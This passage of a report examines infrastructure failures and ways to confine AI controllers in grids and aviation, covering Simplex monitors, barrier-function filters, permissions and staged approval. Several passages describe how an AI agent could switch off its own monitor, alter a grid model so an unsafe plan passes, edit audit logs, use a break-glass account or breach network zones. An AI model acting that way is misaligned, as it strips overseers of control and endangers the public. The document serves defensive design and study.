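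The risk grows when many operators use one model, because a blind spot or a bad update reaches all of them at once. For example, an airline dispatcher's check on SMART would lose much of its value if the airline's software came from the same maker and used the same forecasting model.

### How one lost line becomes a blackout

Electricity divides among all the available paths, with more flowing where the impedance is lower, so nobody can direct it along a chosen line. When a line trips, the power it carried shifts to the remaining lines immediately.

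A city might receive 1,200 MW through four identical lines, each carrying 300 MW, or 71% of its 420 MW limit. If one line trips, the other three carry 400 MW each, or 95% of their limit. Engineers call this grid "N-1 secure", meaning that it can survive the loss of any single element. If a second line trips before anyone has reduced the flow, the last two carry 600 MW each, or 143% of their limit. When one of these trips, the load on the last line rises to 1,200 MW and it trips almost at once.

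In practice, a failure gets worse because a heavily loaded power line heats up and sags, so it may touch a tree. A relay may also mistake the overload for a short circuit, as one did on the Sammis–Star line.

After the loss of a single line, operators usually have time to make the grid N-1 secure again by changing generation or cutting off some customers to save the rest. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force holds that people cannot stop a cascade once it has begun. In 2003 the most important lines failed over the course of an hour. The cascade then took about seven minutes and shut down more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants. An AI system could therefore do great harm just by failing to warn anyone that the grid was one line away from collapse.

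### The North American blackout of August 2003

FirstEnergy, the utility in northern Ohio where the blackout began, lost its alarms shortly after 14:14. The alarm program had stalled while processing one event, and new data piled up behind it. Most of the control system kept collecting valid measurements. The company had no alarm for a failure of the alarm system, so the operators got no warning that they needed to watch the readings by hand.

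At 14:41 the server running the alarm program failed. Its software, including the stalled alarm program, moved automatically to a backup server, which failed 13 minutes later. Screens that normally refreshed every one to three seconds took up to 59 seconds. Computer staff restarted the main server at 15:08 and believed they had fixed the problem, but they did not check with the control room, where the alarms were still not working.

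Three major lines then hit overgrown trees and tripped, at 15:05, 15:32 and 15:41. They were carrying 44%, 88% and 93% of their emergency ratings, so none was overloaded. Neighbouring organisations phoned with warnings, but the operators trusted their own screens, which showed no alarms. At 15:42 an operator told the computer staff that the alarms weren't working. They discussed a full restart, which fixed the fault when it was done the next morning, but decided against it because it would have left the operators with even fewer tools while the grid was in danger.

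The Task Force calculated that cutting off 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron before 16:05:57 could have averted the blackout. That was about an eighth of FirstEnergy's load that afternoon. The company had no automatic scheme for cutting demand, and its operators did not know they needed to cut it. The blackout interrupted 61,800 MW of demand and cost the United States an estimated $4 billion to $10 billion.

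An AI system that monitors a grid could fail in the same way as the alarm program. An anomaly detector that has found nothing looks the same as one that has stopped working, unless it also sends a regular signal that it is running or staff feed it test cases. But the alarm program was conventional code, and its failure was only one cause of the blackout. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) rejects explanations such as "the alarm processor failed" and puts the responsibility on the people and organisations whose decisions left the grid exposed. Better control-room software would not have fixed other problems, such as the untrimmed trees near power lines.

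### The British flight-planning failure of August 2023

NATS, which manages en route air traffic over Britain, lost its automatic processing of flight plans on 28 August 2023. BTW Media puts the start at 08:32. A single valid plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris caused the failure, according to the Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024).

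The software searched the plan for the point where the aircraft would leave British airspace. It rejected two candidates because the airline's original plan did not contain them. The next was Deauville in France, whose code is DVL. The original plan contained DVL, but as the code for Devil's Lake in North Dakota. This made the flight appear to leave British airspace long before entering it. The software treated the result as a critical error and disconnected itself so that controllers would not receive corrupt data. The backup took over, received the same plan and also disconnected itself. Both had stopped within about 20 seconds.

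The two systems had separate rooms, power supplies and data feeds, but they ran the same software on the same type of hardware. This arrangement protects against a broken machine or a cut cable, but not against an input that the software cannot handle.

Recovery was slow. The faulty plan stayed at the front of the queue, so it stopped the system again at every attempt to reconnect. The on-call engineer took an hour and a half to reach the site, and NATS did not ask the manufacturer for help until more than four hours after the failure. The manufacturer estimates that it then found the solution within 30 minutes. Meanwhile, staff typed in plans by hand at about 60 an hour, compared with the usual 800 at busy times. By 13:00 NATS was accepting at most 30 flights an hour, and it lifted the last restrictions at 18:03. The failure affected more than 700,000 people and probably cost £75 million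 to £100 million. Nobody reported a safety incident as a direct result.

A second copy of an AI model would be just as poor a backup for the first. The British software had processed more than 15 million flight plans before meeting this combination. AI could have made the outcome less safe. The British software had a rule for recognising an impossible result, so it stopped. A learned model normally returns an answer to any input it can read, so without a separate check it might have sent controllers a believable but wrong route.

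The case is weaker as evidence that AI would fail more often, because human programmers made this mistake in conventional code. NATS had specified that the software must handle duplicate codes, but the manufacturer missed the necessary logic and neither company's testing caught the error.

### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

The voltage-driven collapse in Spain and Portugal was much faster than the one in Ohio. Alternating current involves reactive power, which moves back and forth between equipment without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage, and many Spanish generators were absorbing it that day. When high voltage triggered a generator's protection, the generator disconnected and stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more generators disconnected.

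ENTSO-E timed the main losses of generation. Generators supplying 355 MW tripped in the Granada area at 12:32:57, followed by another 727 MW in Badajoz at 12:33:16 and 928 MW across five provinces one second later. At 12:33:19 the peninsula's grid lost synchronism with the rest of Europe. Digital Substation puts the full blackout at 12:33:29, which was 32 seconds after the first of these losses.

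Many solar and wind plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, regardless of voltage. When a plant halved its output, it also halved the reactive power it absorbed to hold the voltage down. Spain allowed up to 435 kilovolts on its main lines, compared with 420 in Portugal, and this left little margin below the level at which generators disconnect. Many protection settings departed from the rules or did not suit the grid's needs. Some conventional generators also absorbed less reactive power than the rules required and faced no financial penalty.

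Thousands of ordinary devices brought down the grid by following settings that protected each device, and no AI had to fail for that to happen. A person approving each action would have had 19 seconds between the first loss and the second, and about one second after that.

The case also shows how hard it would be to train a model to control voltage in such an emergency. Europe had never had a blackout from excess voltage, so historical records contained no examples. Engineers could simulate some, but they would first have to anticipate the danger, and according to Digital Substation, the operators' calculations that morning had found the system N-1 secure.

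### The US East Coast outage of September 2026

On 21 September 2026, the day the FAA launched SMART, a telecommunications failure stopped flights to New York, Philadelphia, Boston and Washington for hours. The fault was in the connections to a Philadelphia facility that also handles traffic for Newark airport. Newark received no commercial arrivals for about eight hours, according to Travel Noire's *How A Cut Fiber-Optic Cable Helped Disrupt Thousands Of Flights Across America*. The disruption spread as aircraft and crews failed to arrive for their next flights, and about 9,500 flights were late or cancelled.

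Officials first said the main circuit had failed and technicians had then found the backup line cut, WVIA reported. Two days later, FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford gave a different sequence of events. Error messages on the main circuit had led the agency to switch to the backup on 20 September so that its contractor could look for the fault. The next day, a construction crew working for New Jersey Transit accidentally cut the backup, according to The Straits Times' *US FAA says error messages in telecommunications circuit prompted shift to backup*.

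The later account is more useful because it implies that the facility spent its last hours before the outage on a backup that had no working backup of its own. A control room that had switched off a faulty AI model and was running on its older software would be in the same position. It could keep operating, but if the older software also failed, it would have no system to fall back on.

The same Philadelphia facility had already lost radar and radio for 90 seconds in April 2025, when a main line failed and its backup did not start (Bloomberg, *Newark Backup Data Line Failed Before 90-Second Radar Outage*, 2025). That September, multiple failures in a local company's data service disrupted flights in Dallas (Aviation Week, *Cut Cables Trigger Dallas Flight Disruptions*).

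Cable problems caused the outage, according to the official accounts, which contain no evidence that SMART contributed. Better AI would not have repaired the connection. A model that runs in a distant data centre depends on cables like these, so an outage could cut off its advice just when traffic managers most need to rearrange flights.

### How many infrastructure failures has AI caused?

A search of the web and research papers found no power grid or air traffic incident in which a learned model was a cause. The search was small and did not cover news archives or military incidents, so this finding is provisional. The best-known military cases, such as the shooting down of allied aircraft by Patriot missile batteries in 2003, involved older automation and errors by the people supervising it.

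The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near-harms, held 1,366 distinct incidents in March 2026, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The database's contributors sorted an early set of about 100 incidents by sector. Ten affected transport, and the sectors listed did not include energy. Transport is a broad category, so these ten incidents are weak evidence about air traffic control.

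Some databases link AI to trouble on the grid, but the trouble comes from the electricity AI uses, not from AI controlling the grid. OECD's *AI Data Centers Cause Power Grid Instability and Blackout Risks* (2025) concerns the strain that data centres put on supply, especially in Texas. OECD's *AI-Induced Power Fluctuations Damage Data Center Infrastructure* (2026) describes power swings from AI computing that wear out batteries, generators and cooling units. These are real problems for grid operators, but any other computing that used power as unevenly would cause much the same ones.

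A count of zero recorded failures is weak evidence of safety. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) points out that AI incident databases depend mainly on press reports, whereas aviation has specialist investigators who publish detailed findings. If a model's poor forecast led a control room to hold too little reserve, the press might report the power shortage without learning of the model's role. Learned models also have very little direct control over power lines or aircraft so far, so they have had few opportunities to cause a failure that anyone would record.

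## How can a simple trusted controller confine a complex AI one?

A simple controller can confine an AI one by checking each command before it reaches the equipment and taking over while there is still time to recover. Engineers call this runtime assurance. They need to verify only the check and the simple controller, however complex the AI is. The method works best for numerical limits on measurable quantities, such as a power line's temperature or an aircraft's height. It does not protect against dangers that nobody thought to include, and it cannot verify that a weapon is aimed at the right target.

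### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, set out the best-known design, Simplex, in his 2001 paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008), whose thesis Sha supervised, describes it as combining two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with a program that sorts a list. A fast but unverified program does the sorting, and a simple test checks whether the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, a slower program that engineers have proved correct does the job instead. Controlling equipment is harder, because often nobody can check whether a command is the right one. Simplex therefore checks only whether the simple controller could still recover the system after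 the command. The monitor rejects any command that might make recovery impossible, but it allows wasteful or pointless commands that pass this test.

Suppose an AI is flying a drone at 18 metres per second towards an airport boundary that it must not cross. The backup controller can only brake, at 2 metres per second squared. Stopping from a speed v takes v²/4 metres, so the drone needs 81 metres. When it is 100 metres from the boundary, the AI proposes to hold its speed for another second. That would leave 82 metres, which is enough to stop, so the monitor lets the command through. A second later the AI proposes the same thing. This time only 64 metres would remain, so the monitor rejects the command and the backup controller brakes, stopping the drone one metre short of the boundary.

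*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) gives the general rule. Let x be the system's current state (for the drone, its distance and speed), F the model that predicts the next state, and S the set of states from which the backup can keep the system within its limits indefinitely.

if F(x, AI's command) is in S, apply the AI's command; otherwise apply the backup's

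The rule works because the backup can keep the system in S whenever it starts there. At every step, either the AI's command keeps the system in S or the backup does. S is smaller than the set of states that obey the limit, because some of those states lead unavoidably to a violation. For example, a drone 64 metres from the boundary and flying towards it at 18 metres per second has not crossed it, but can no longer avoid doing so.

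Engineers can calculate S beforehand, or the computer can simulate the backup's manoeuvre before accepting each command. For complicated systems, the sets engineers can calculate beforehand are often much smaller than necessary, so the backup interrupts the AI too often. Simulation avoids this but relies on an accurate forecast of the whole manoeuvre.

Designers also have to decide when the AI gets control back. If the AI regains control as soon as the system is safe, it may push it straight back toward the limit, and the commands then jump back and forth, which can wear out equipment. Alternatively, the backup can stay in charge until the system meets a further condition or a person hands control back.

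*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), which applies Simplex to learned controllers, stresses that the backup doesn't have to do everything the AI does. On a grid, the backup could keep the system stable without looking for the cheapest mix of power stations. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated flight software should stay within the range that a simpler controller can handle. The simpler one uses rules from the Boeing 747, which had been in use for more than 25 years.

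Sha also says engineers must still verify that the simple part runs on time, that it works despite faults elsewhere, and that the complex software cannot corrupt it. The last condition is hard to meet with an AI agent, because an agent with administrator rights on the computer that runs the monitor could change the monitor or switch it off.

### Ground-collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

The US Air Force has used a system of this kind since 2014, with a human pilot in place of the AI. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) constantly predicts the path an F-16 would follow if it pulled up now. If that path comes too close to the terrain, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity.

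In May 2016 a student pilot flying over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while the instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover. Hobbs and colleagues report that Auto GCAS pulled the jet out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The system has saved 13 pilots in 12 incidents, according to *Auto GCAS*, a page by its maker, Lockheed Martin. Flying a working aircraft into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 fatalities, and the system can prevent 98% of these, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*. The 98% is an estimate by an organisation promoting its own technology, but the rescues did happen. The U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) shows that the system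 was still in service in March 2026.

Its developers ranked "do no harm" first among their requirements, "do not interfere" second and preventing collisions third. They knew pilots would switch off a system that kept interrupting them, and one pilot said a single false alarm would probably be enough. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The developers concluded that pilots would not find a recovery a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment.

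Pilots can interrupt a recovery or turn the system off. That right makes sense for a trained pilot, but an AI pilot should not be able to disable its own monitor. The right would have to go to a person, who might be on the ground and know less about the situation than a pilot in the cockpit.

Auto GCAS shows that a simple, predefined manoeuvre can save a system whose main controller nobody can verify. But avoiding the ground suits this method unusually well, because the ground doesn't move and climbing is almost always safe. The method is harder to apply to a power grid, where no single action is nearly always right.

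### Shields

A Simplex backup takes control away from the AI completely, whereas a shield removes only the unsafe actions from the AI's options and lets it choose among the rest.

In the earlier example of a city that has lost one of its four power lines, an AI agent might choose between switching out another line for maintenance, changing a power station's output and waiting. Switching out another line would overload the remaining two lines, so the shield removes that action. The agent then picks whichever of the other two actions it rates higher. Developers can also use a shield during training, so that the AI learns without trying dangerous actions.

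A shield is reliable only if its rule for sorting safe actions from unsafe ones is correct. Some researchers train a neural network to act as this rule. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) points out that the shield is not guaranteed to be correct unless the network has been formally verified.

### Control barrier functions

Shields suit short lists of separate actions, but a power station's output can take any value in a range. For commands like this, engineers can use a control barrier function, written h(x), which measures how much margin is left. It is positive inside the safe set, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. The filter allows only commands that satisfy

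dh/dt ≥ −αh

The margin may shrink each minute by no more than a fixed fraction, α, of its present size. The AI can use up a large margin quickly but must slow down near the limit. Even if the margin always shrinks as fast as the rule permits, it follows the curve h(0) × e^(−αt), which never reaches zero.

If the AI's proposal breaks the rule, a small optimisation finds the permitted command u that is closest to it:

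minimise (u − AI's command)², subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh

Take a power line at 80 °C with a limit of 100 °C, so that h = 100 − T = 20. At a constant flow, the line gradually approaches a steady temperature, Ts, with a time constant of 10 minutes:

dT/dt = (Ts − T) / 10

With α = 0.05 per minute, the margin may shrink by at most 0.05 × 20 = 1 °C a minute. The line's warming rate, (Ts − 80) / 10, can therefore be at most 1 °C a minute, so dispatch passes only if its steady temperature, Ts, is 90 °C or less.

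Now suppose an AI proposes a dispatch that would take the line to 110 °C. The line would warm at 3 °C a minute at first and pass its limit after 11 minutes. The filter reduces the dispatch so that the line would only reach 90 °C. If the air is at 20 °C and the heating is proportional to the square of the current, this lowers the current by about 12%.

The filter repeats the calculation as the line warms up. In general, the highest steady temperature it permits is T + 10α(100 − T), which depends heavily on the choice of α:

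| Line temperature now (°C) | Highest Ts with α = 0.05 | With α = 0.10 | With α = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 90 | 100 | 110 |
| 90 | 95 | 100 | 105 |
| 96 | 98 | 100 | 102 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The lowest α leaves some safe capacity unused, because the filter at first allows only a flow that settles at 90 °C when the line could safely carry one that settles at 100 °C. With α = 0.15, the filter allows the AI's original proposal when the line is at 80 °C, then cuts it back as the line warms. This uses the line's ability to carry extra power for a short time, but leaves operators less margin if something else goes wrong. Choosing α is therefore one way people set the AI's limits in advance.

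### What recent experiments found

Filters have kept simulated grids and a real fighter jet within most of their limits. There is less evidence that filters work with learned controllers, and one of the most relevant experiments found no benefit from filtering the AI's actions.

*Power System CBFs* (2026) describes simulations on two standard test grids. In one case, rising demand pushed the voltage outside its permitted range without the filter. With the filter, all four supervised voltages and all four supervised frequencies stayed within limits. In another case, the filter reduced the worst voltage violation by a factor of about 5.6 but could not eliminate it, because it could adjust the equipment only within a limited range. The optimisation took 0.27 milliseconds per step, about a sixtieth of one cycle of a 60 Hz grid, although preparing its inputs took longer.

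One practical problem is where to run the filter. In *Decentralized Control Barrier Function Filters for Frequency Containment With Inverters*, Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese (2026) first define an ideal filter for grid frequency, which they call impractical because it needs central control and a model of the grid. They replace it with a small filter at each inverter, the device that connects a battery or solar panel to the grid. These local filters use only the local frequency and its rate of change, and they were tested on a detailed simulation of a 39-node grid. They give a weaker guarantee than the ideal filter, which would keep the frequency within its limit. For the local filters, Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese instead estimate mathematically how far the frequency might stray past that limit.

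Filters could also supervise the central software that sends power stations their output targets, to keep the flow on each line within limits. *Multi-time-scale Control of Power Systems* (2026) proposes this as a direction for research. It also warns that calculating a rate of change from frequency readings can amplify noise, so engineers must design the filter and the measuring equipment together.

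*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports the best test on real hardware, held in September 2024 at Edwards Air Force Base in California. The team put a barrier-function filter on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16, and over five flights told the pilot to try to break limits on height, position and g-force. The filter continually predicted whether a standard recovery turn would still keep the aircraft within its limits. As the margin shrank, the filter mixed more of the recovery command into the pilot's own.

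The filter passed all 14 tests. In one, it kept the aircraft between 18,700 and 22,700 feet while the pilot tried to fly out of that range. In another, it had almost full control for about 25 seconds as the pilot tried to bank across a boundary. But the g-force exceeded its limit by fractions of a g because the aircraft's controls responded in a more complicated way than the filter's model assumed. The aircraft also bobbed up and down when the pilot pushed against the height limits, and near the lower limit the filter intervened earlier than necessary. Singletary runs a company that sells this kind of technology, so independent flight tests would be valuable. The filter supervised a human pilot throughout, although an AI can also fly the same aircraft.

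Researchers had earlier applied runtime assurance to a neural network that taxis aircraft. Zongo and Wei (2026), in *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*, got a much less encouraging result with a learned controller for keeping drones apart. They simulated about 65 delivery drones at a time on crossing routes, where a learned policy controlled whether each drone slowed down, held its speed or sped up. They falsified the drones' satellite-navigation positions by up to 60 metres to hide approaching traffic, and ran each setting 100 times. They counted a near-collision whenever two drones came within 100 metres.

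Zongo and Wei first tried filtering the policy's actions. For each drone, the filter worked out the most dangerous traffic consistent with the false readings and picked the closest of the three actions that met a barrier condition. This made no measurable difference, and when the filter gave the most weight to how fast drones were closing, it did worse than no filter. The filter nearly always found an action that met its condition, but the drones still came too close. They attribute this to the filter looking only one second ahead and disrupting longer manoeuvres that the policy had learned.

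They then corrected the policy's inputs but not its actions, giving it the most dangerous traffic picture consistent with the readings. Near-collisions fell from an average of 0.24 per run to 0.02. But near-collisions rose from 0.02 to 0.08 per run when the satellite positions were accurate, or from two to eight in 100 runs. Those counts are small, but they suggest that false alarms can also cause danger. The correction probably also slows traffic, but the researchers did not measure this.

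The corrected inputs worked better, but they do not confine the AI. Safety still depends on how the learned policy responds, and Zongo and Wei acknowledge that the method offers no guarantee by itself. An engineer who must prove that a limit will hold may still have to filter the actions, and would need a better barrier function than this one.

Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, had more success with Simplex on a ground robot. The system chose among several backup controllers according to the situation, which gave the main controller more freedom to act. It kept the robot safe when the researchers introduced faults and when the main controller had learned by imitation. Jäger and colleagues criticise filters for making commands jump back and forth, a problem that Hobbs and colleagues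 associate with Simplex. The bobbing F-16 suggests that a gradual filter can still have this problem.

### When the model or the measurements are wrong

Every guarantee here depends on a model of the equipment. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha (2018) explain in *RSimplex* that physical damage can change how a system behaves so much that the backup's safe set no longer applies. They add a second monitor that estimates how far the system has departed from its model and switches to a more robust backup when the difference grows too large. But they assume that sensors and actuators keep working.

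A small error in the model can let the line overheat even when the thermometer is accurate and every command satisfies the filter's rule. In the power line example, suppose the wind drops and the current heats the line 10% further above the air temperature than the model predicts. If the AI keeps using all the flow that the filter allows with α = 0.05, the line passes 100 °C after about 17 minutes. Engineers could allow for the error by assuming the worst case from the start. At 80 °C, the filter would then permit only enough flow for the line to settle at about 84 °C according to the model, instead of 90 °C.

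Sometimes engineers don't have an accurate enough model of a system to calculate its worst case. Flight testing has this problem because its purpose is to find out how a new aircraft behaves. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) uses many simulated flights to calibrate a monitor that warns the pilot of likely danger. The monitor's alerts have a statistical basis, which is weaker than a proof that the aircraft will stay within limits.

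False measurements can defeat both the filter and the AI if they rely on the same sensors. The tampered meters in the earlier example would make a filter overestimate a line's spare capacity by 40 MW. Zongo and Wei's correction handles false positions and speeds within a chosen bound, but it relies on accurate headings for the drones. An attacker who could also falsify headings could make a drone flying straight at another appear to be crossing its path.

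Designers can add checks for missing signals and impossible values. Auto GCAS will not start a recovery if a subsystem it needs has failed, because bad data might make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. This is sensible, but it leaves the pilot unprotected until the fault clears.

### When nobody wrote the hazard down

A filter enforces only the limits people give it. In some of the F-16 tests, the aircraft lost speed rapidly while staying within its limits on height, position and g-force. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding limits on pitch and on the angle at which the wings meet the air.

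The Iberian blackout shows how serious an omission could be. A filter that checked only frequency and line flows would not have blocked the damping measures that raised the voltage that day. Engineers would now know to add voltage limits, but they might well have left them out before the blackout.

Commands that are each safe on their own can also lead to failure together. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that existing filters mainly check for immediate dangers such as collisions. Its own filter also checks whether a high-level command leaves a vehicle able to reach its checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and stay within its remaining budget. An air traffic planner could use a similar check on whether a reroute leaves enough fuel to divert, but only if someone has thought to include fuel in the check.

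### When there is no safe state to fall back on

A power grid must keep matching generation to demand, whereas a car can stop and an aircraft can circle while its fuel lasts. The grid's backup therefore has to be fail-operational, meaning that it keeps the system working after a failure. The backup is usually conventional automation that is already running and has enough reserve power to use.

In the line example, the operator could always reduce the flow. On a real grid, this may require another power station to increase its output, which can take minutes, or the operator may have to cut off customers. If neither can happen in time, no permitted command exists. The same problem occurred in the simulated grid where the filter could not remove a voltage violation. Engineers can make the filter intervene earlier, while the backup can still act, but this leaves some capacity unused.

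Missile defence may have no safe fallback. Engineers can build a backup that always holds fire. This would protect an airliner that the software has mistaken for a missile, but it would leave a ship exposed if the target really is a missile.

### When several controllers share the same margin

Two filters that each work correctly can still overload a line together. If a line has room for another 90 MW and two filters each approve an extra 60 MW at the same moment, the line ends up 30 MW over its limit. A central filter could prevent this, but it would need fast and reliable connections to all the equipment. The alternative is to give each controller a fixed share, such as 45 MW, though one may then run short while another has room to spare.

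The mathematics also becomes harder when control is split among controllers that each observe only part of the system. A central supervisor can work out everything its observations reveal about the system's state. Separate controllers generally cannot do this, according to *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026), because what each can infer depends on what the others would have done in situations it cannot observe.

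Safety monitors can conflict even on a single aircraft. If one commands a climb to avoid the ground and another commands a turn to avoid a forbidden zone, the aircraft may not be able to do both. Hobbs and colleagues describe a design that deals with the most urgent danger first, as a human pilot would, and may therefore enter the forbidden zone. A combined system can look for a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it costs more and takes longer to develop.

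### When no sensor can measure the harm

This method suits some limits on weapons. A barrier function can keep a drone inside an area a commander has drawn on a map. A shield can rule out any target within a set distance of a listed hospital, or block firing after a certain hour. In network defence, a shield can stop software from disconnecting the machines that carry a headquarters' orders.

No sensor measures whether the person in a building is a combatant, so engineers cannot write that condition as a margin that shrinks towards zero. They could use another AI model's estimate as the safety variable, but the filter would then depend on the kind of judgement it was supposed to check. If the software has picked the wrong person, the filter will still allow the strike if it is inside the permitted area, far from any hospital and within the permitted hours.

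The Simplex rule cannot separate right lethal strikes from wrong ones either. It allows a command only if the backup could still recover afterwards, and no backup can undo a death, so applied literally it would reject every lethal strike. If a commander wants to permit some of them, a person has to decide which ones, either at the time or beforehand.

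## What can network design, permissions and fallback achieve?

Network design and permissions can make many harmful commands impossible to send, whatever the AI proposes. Permissions also keep an AI from altering its own safety filter. A working fallback lets people take an AI system out of service without causing an outage. These measures offer little protection when a person believes bad advice and carries it out.

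### What nine security agencies advised in December 2025

Nine security agencies from seven countries, including CISA and ASD's ACSC, jointly published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* on 3 December 2025. According to its disclaimer, the advice imposes no requirements and following it is voluntary.

The guidance has four principles. The first is to understand AI, including how it fails and what training staff need. The second is to ask whether a job in operational technology (OT) needs AI, since an established tool may be enough and AI adds hardware, software and points of attack. The third, on governance and testing, is to give named people defined responsibilities and to run a new system on test equipment before it reaches the live plant. The fourth is to build in human oversight and a way for the AI to fail without disrupting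 operations.

The agencies' view that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions comes from doubts about reliability. A model can invent a plausible but false answer. Developers also usually build in some randomness, so the same question can get different answers. Doubts about invented answers may weaken as models improve, and they have improved a great deal since 2025. Randomness makes even a good model harder to test, because one correct answer does not guarantee the next.

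When an AI adjusts control logic directly, the agencies want operators to involve a person if, for example, a reading crosses a safety threshold or two sensors disagree. An AI that adjusts a transformer might act alone while the voltage stays within 2% of its nominal value, but need a person's approval outside that range.

CISA and ASD's ACSC also want operators to set thresholds for going back to non-AI systems. A control room might return to its older demand forecast if the AI's error averages more than 3% over six half-hours. This works for forecasts because actual demand is known within the half hour. But a poor switching plan may cause no trouble for months, until a particular fault exposes it, so past performance gives little warning.

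The agencies' two worked examples are both about software that predicts when machinery will need maintenance. In one, a generator's owner wants 30 days' warning of failures and 25% less downtime. Software like this can be wrong for a day without hurting anyone. The agencies give less advice on controllers that must act within seconds. They prefer to keep a person in the loop, but a person would be too slow in these cases.

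### One breaker command, from the AI to the equipment

Suppose a town draws 60 MW through two lines, and one is out for repair. An AI agent on the utility's office network detects that the other line is running hot and proposes opening that line's breaker, which would cool the line but black out the town.

The agent gets its readings by one-way transfer. Equipment on the OT side pushes copies of its data out, and nobody on the office network can open a connection back in. CISA and ASD's ACSC prefer pushing data out because standing access into OT would give attackers a permanent route through the AI system. The strictest version uses a data diode, hardware that carries data in only one direction. It might be a glass fibre with a light source at the OT end and only a detector at the other, so a stolen password cannot reverse the flow. With a diode and no other connection, the agent's command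 cannot reach the breaker unless an operator types it in. The diode also blocks acknowledgements, so the sender has to number its messages and repeat them in case some get lost.

If the utility wants proposals to arrive without retyping, it has to build an inbound connection and restrict what it carries. A gateway can accept only switching proposals in a fixed format and discard everything else.

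Permissions then determine what the agent's account may do. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), a paper from five US departments and agencies, recommends read and write permissions for individual data points within a controller. The agent's account might be allowed to read all 2,000 points at a substation and add entries to a queue, but not to write to any of the points. The gateway would then refuse a direct order to open the breaker without anyone having to judge whether the order was sensible. The paper also recommends "just-in-time" access, which expires after a set period, so an agent that helps with a two-hour repair would lose its extra rights afterwards.

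The proposal is now queued for staged approval, in which software simulates it, an engineer reviews the result, and a second person releases the order. Here the simulation shows the town losing its supply, so the proposal should go no further. The agent must not be able to influence this check, because an agent that could raise the line's rating in the grid model could make its own unsafe plan pass. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* describes a first step towards agents that run grid simulations for transmission operators, with access that depends on the user's role. *Human-Supervised Artificial Intelligence Researchers in Electric Power Systems* (2026) adds that retrieving documents, running code and changing assumptions need separate permissions.

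Approval should also cover one exact order and expire quickly. Suppose the repaired line returns at 14:00, and an engineer approves opening the other line at 14:05. If the repaired line trips at 14:10, carrying out that order at 14:12 would black out the town.

If everyone misses the problem, the order reaches the substation, where interlocks block dangerous sequences, such as opening a disconnector (a switch that cannot safely interrupt a heavy current) while its line is carrying load. Protective relays continue to monitor for short circuits. Both are independent of the AI only if it cannot alter them. CISA and its partners therefore recommend separating control systems from safety systems, and requiring a second proof of identity before anyone changes the firmware or logic of critical equipment. The second proof is often physical access, which software does not have.

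Ordinary interlocks and relays would probably let this command through, though. Engineers design them to protect machinery and crews, and opening a breaker damages nothing because breakers are built to interrupt current. Engineers would have to add a special rule against cutting off a town's last supply.

A log records the proposal, the approvals and the switching, and the agent appears in it under its own identity. If the agent used an engineer's login, investigators could not tell whether the engineer or the software had acted. The log cannot stop an action as it happens, and it is of little use unless it is stored where the agent cannot edit it.

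Several imperfect safeguards can be strong together if they fail independently. Suppose the agent queues 12 harmful orders a year. The simulation misses one in 20, the engineer one in 10 and a purpose-built interlock one in 100:

12 × 1/20 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 0.0006 a year, or one in about 1,700 years

If the engineer trusts the simulation, and so misses every harmful order that the simulation misses, one gets through about every 170 years. The rate rises to one every 20 months if the agent can also rewrite the interlock.

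### Where network barriers fall short

Zero trust is an approach to security that gives users and devices no privileges just for being inside a network. Every user and device has to prove its identity, and engineers plan as if an intruder had already got in. The guide that CISA and its partners published on 29 April 2026 is mainly about human intruders, but its advice also suits AI agents, which can misuse a login with too many permissions just as an intruder can.

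The guide describes dividing a network into separate zones as one of the most effective controls in OT, but "not foolproof". People bridge gaps that were supposed to isolate equipment, misconfigure virtual networks and write access rules too loosely. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute found that OpenAI models broke through its hardest simulated company network when nobody was defending it. This implies that operators should not rely on network barriers alone to contain a capable AI.

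Old equipment makes the problem worse. Most OT networks run without authentication or encryption, so a device may obey any well-formed command. Operators then have to check identities before users reach the devices, usually at a jump host, a hardened computer through which all remote users must pass. An agent that gets past the jump host may face no further checks.

Security measures can also cause outages. If equipment encrypts its messages and a digital certificate expires, the messages may stop. CISA and its partners generally prioritise signing messages over encrypting them. A signature lets the receiver check who sent a command and leaves the command readable.

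Operators must be able to reach equipment when the normal login system fails. One way to provide this emergency access is a "break-glass" account, which bypasses the usual restrictions, works for a limited time and leaves a detailed audit trail. An AI agent with the password to that account would have no meaningful limits, so the password should be kept where the agent cannot read it, such as on paper in a locked cabinet.

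### AI that arrives inside a product

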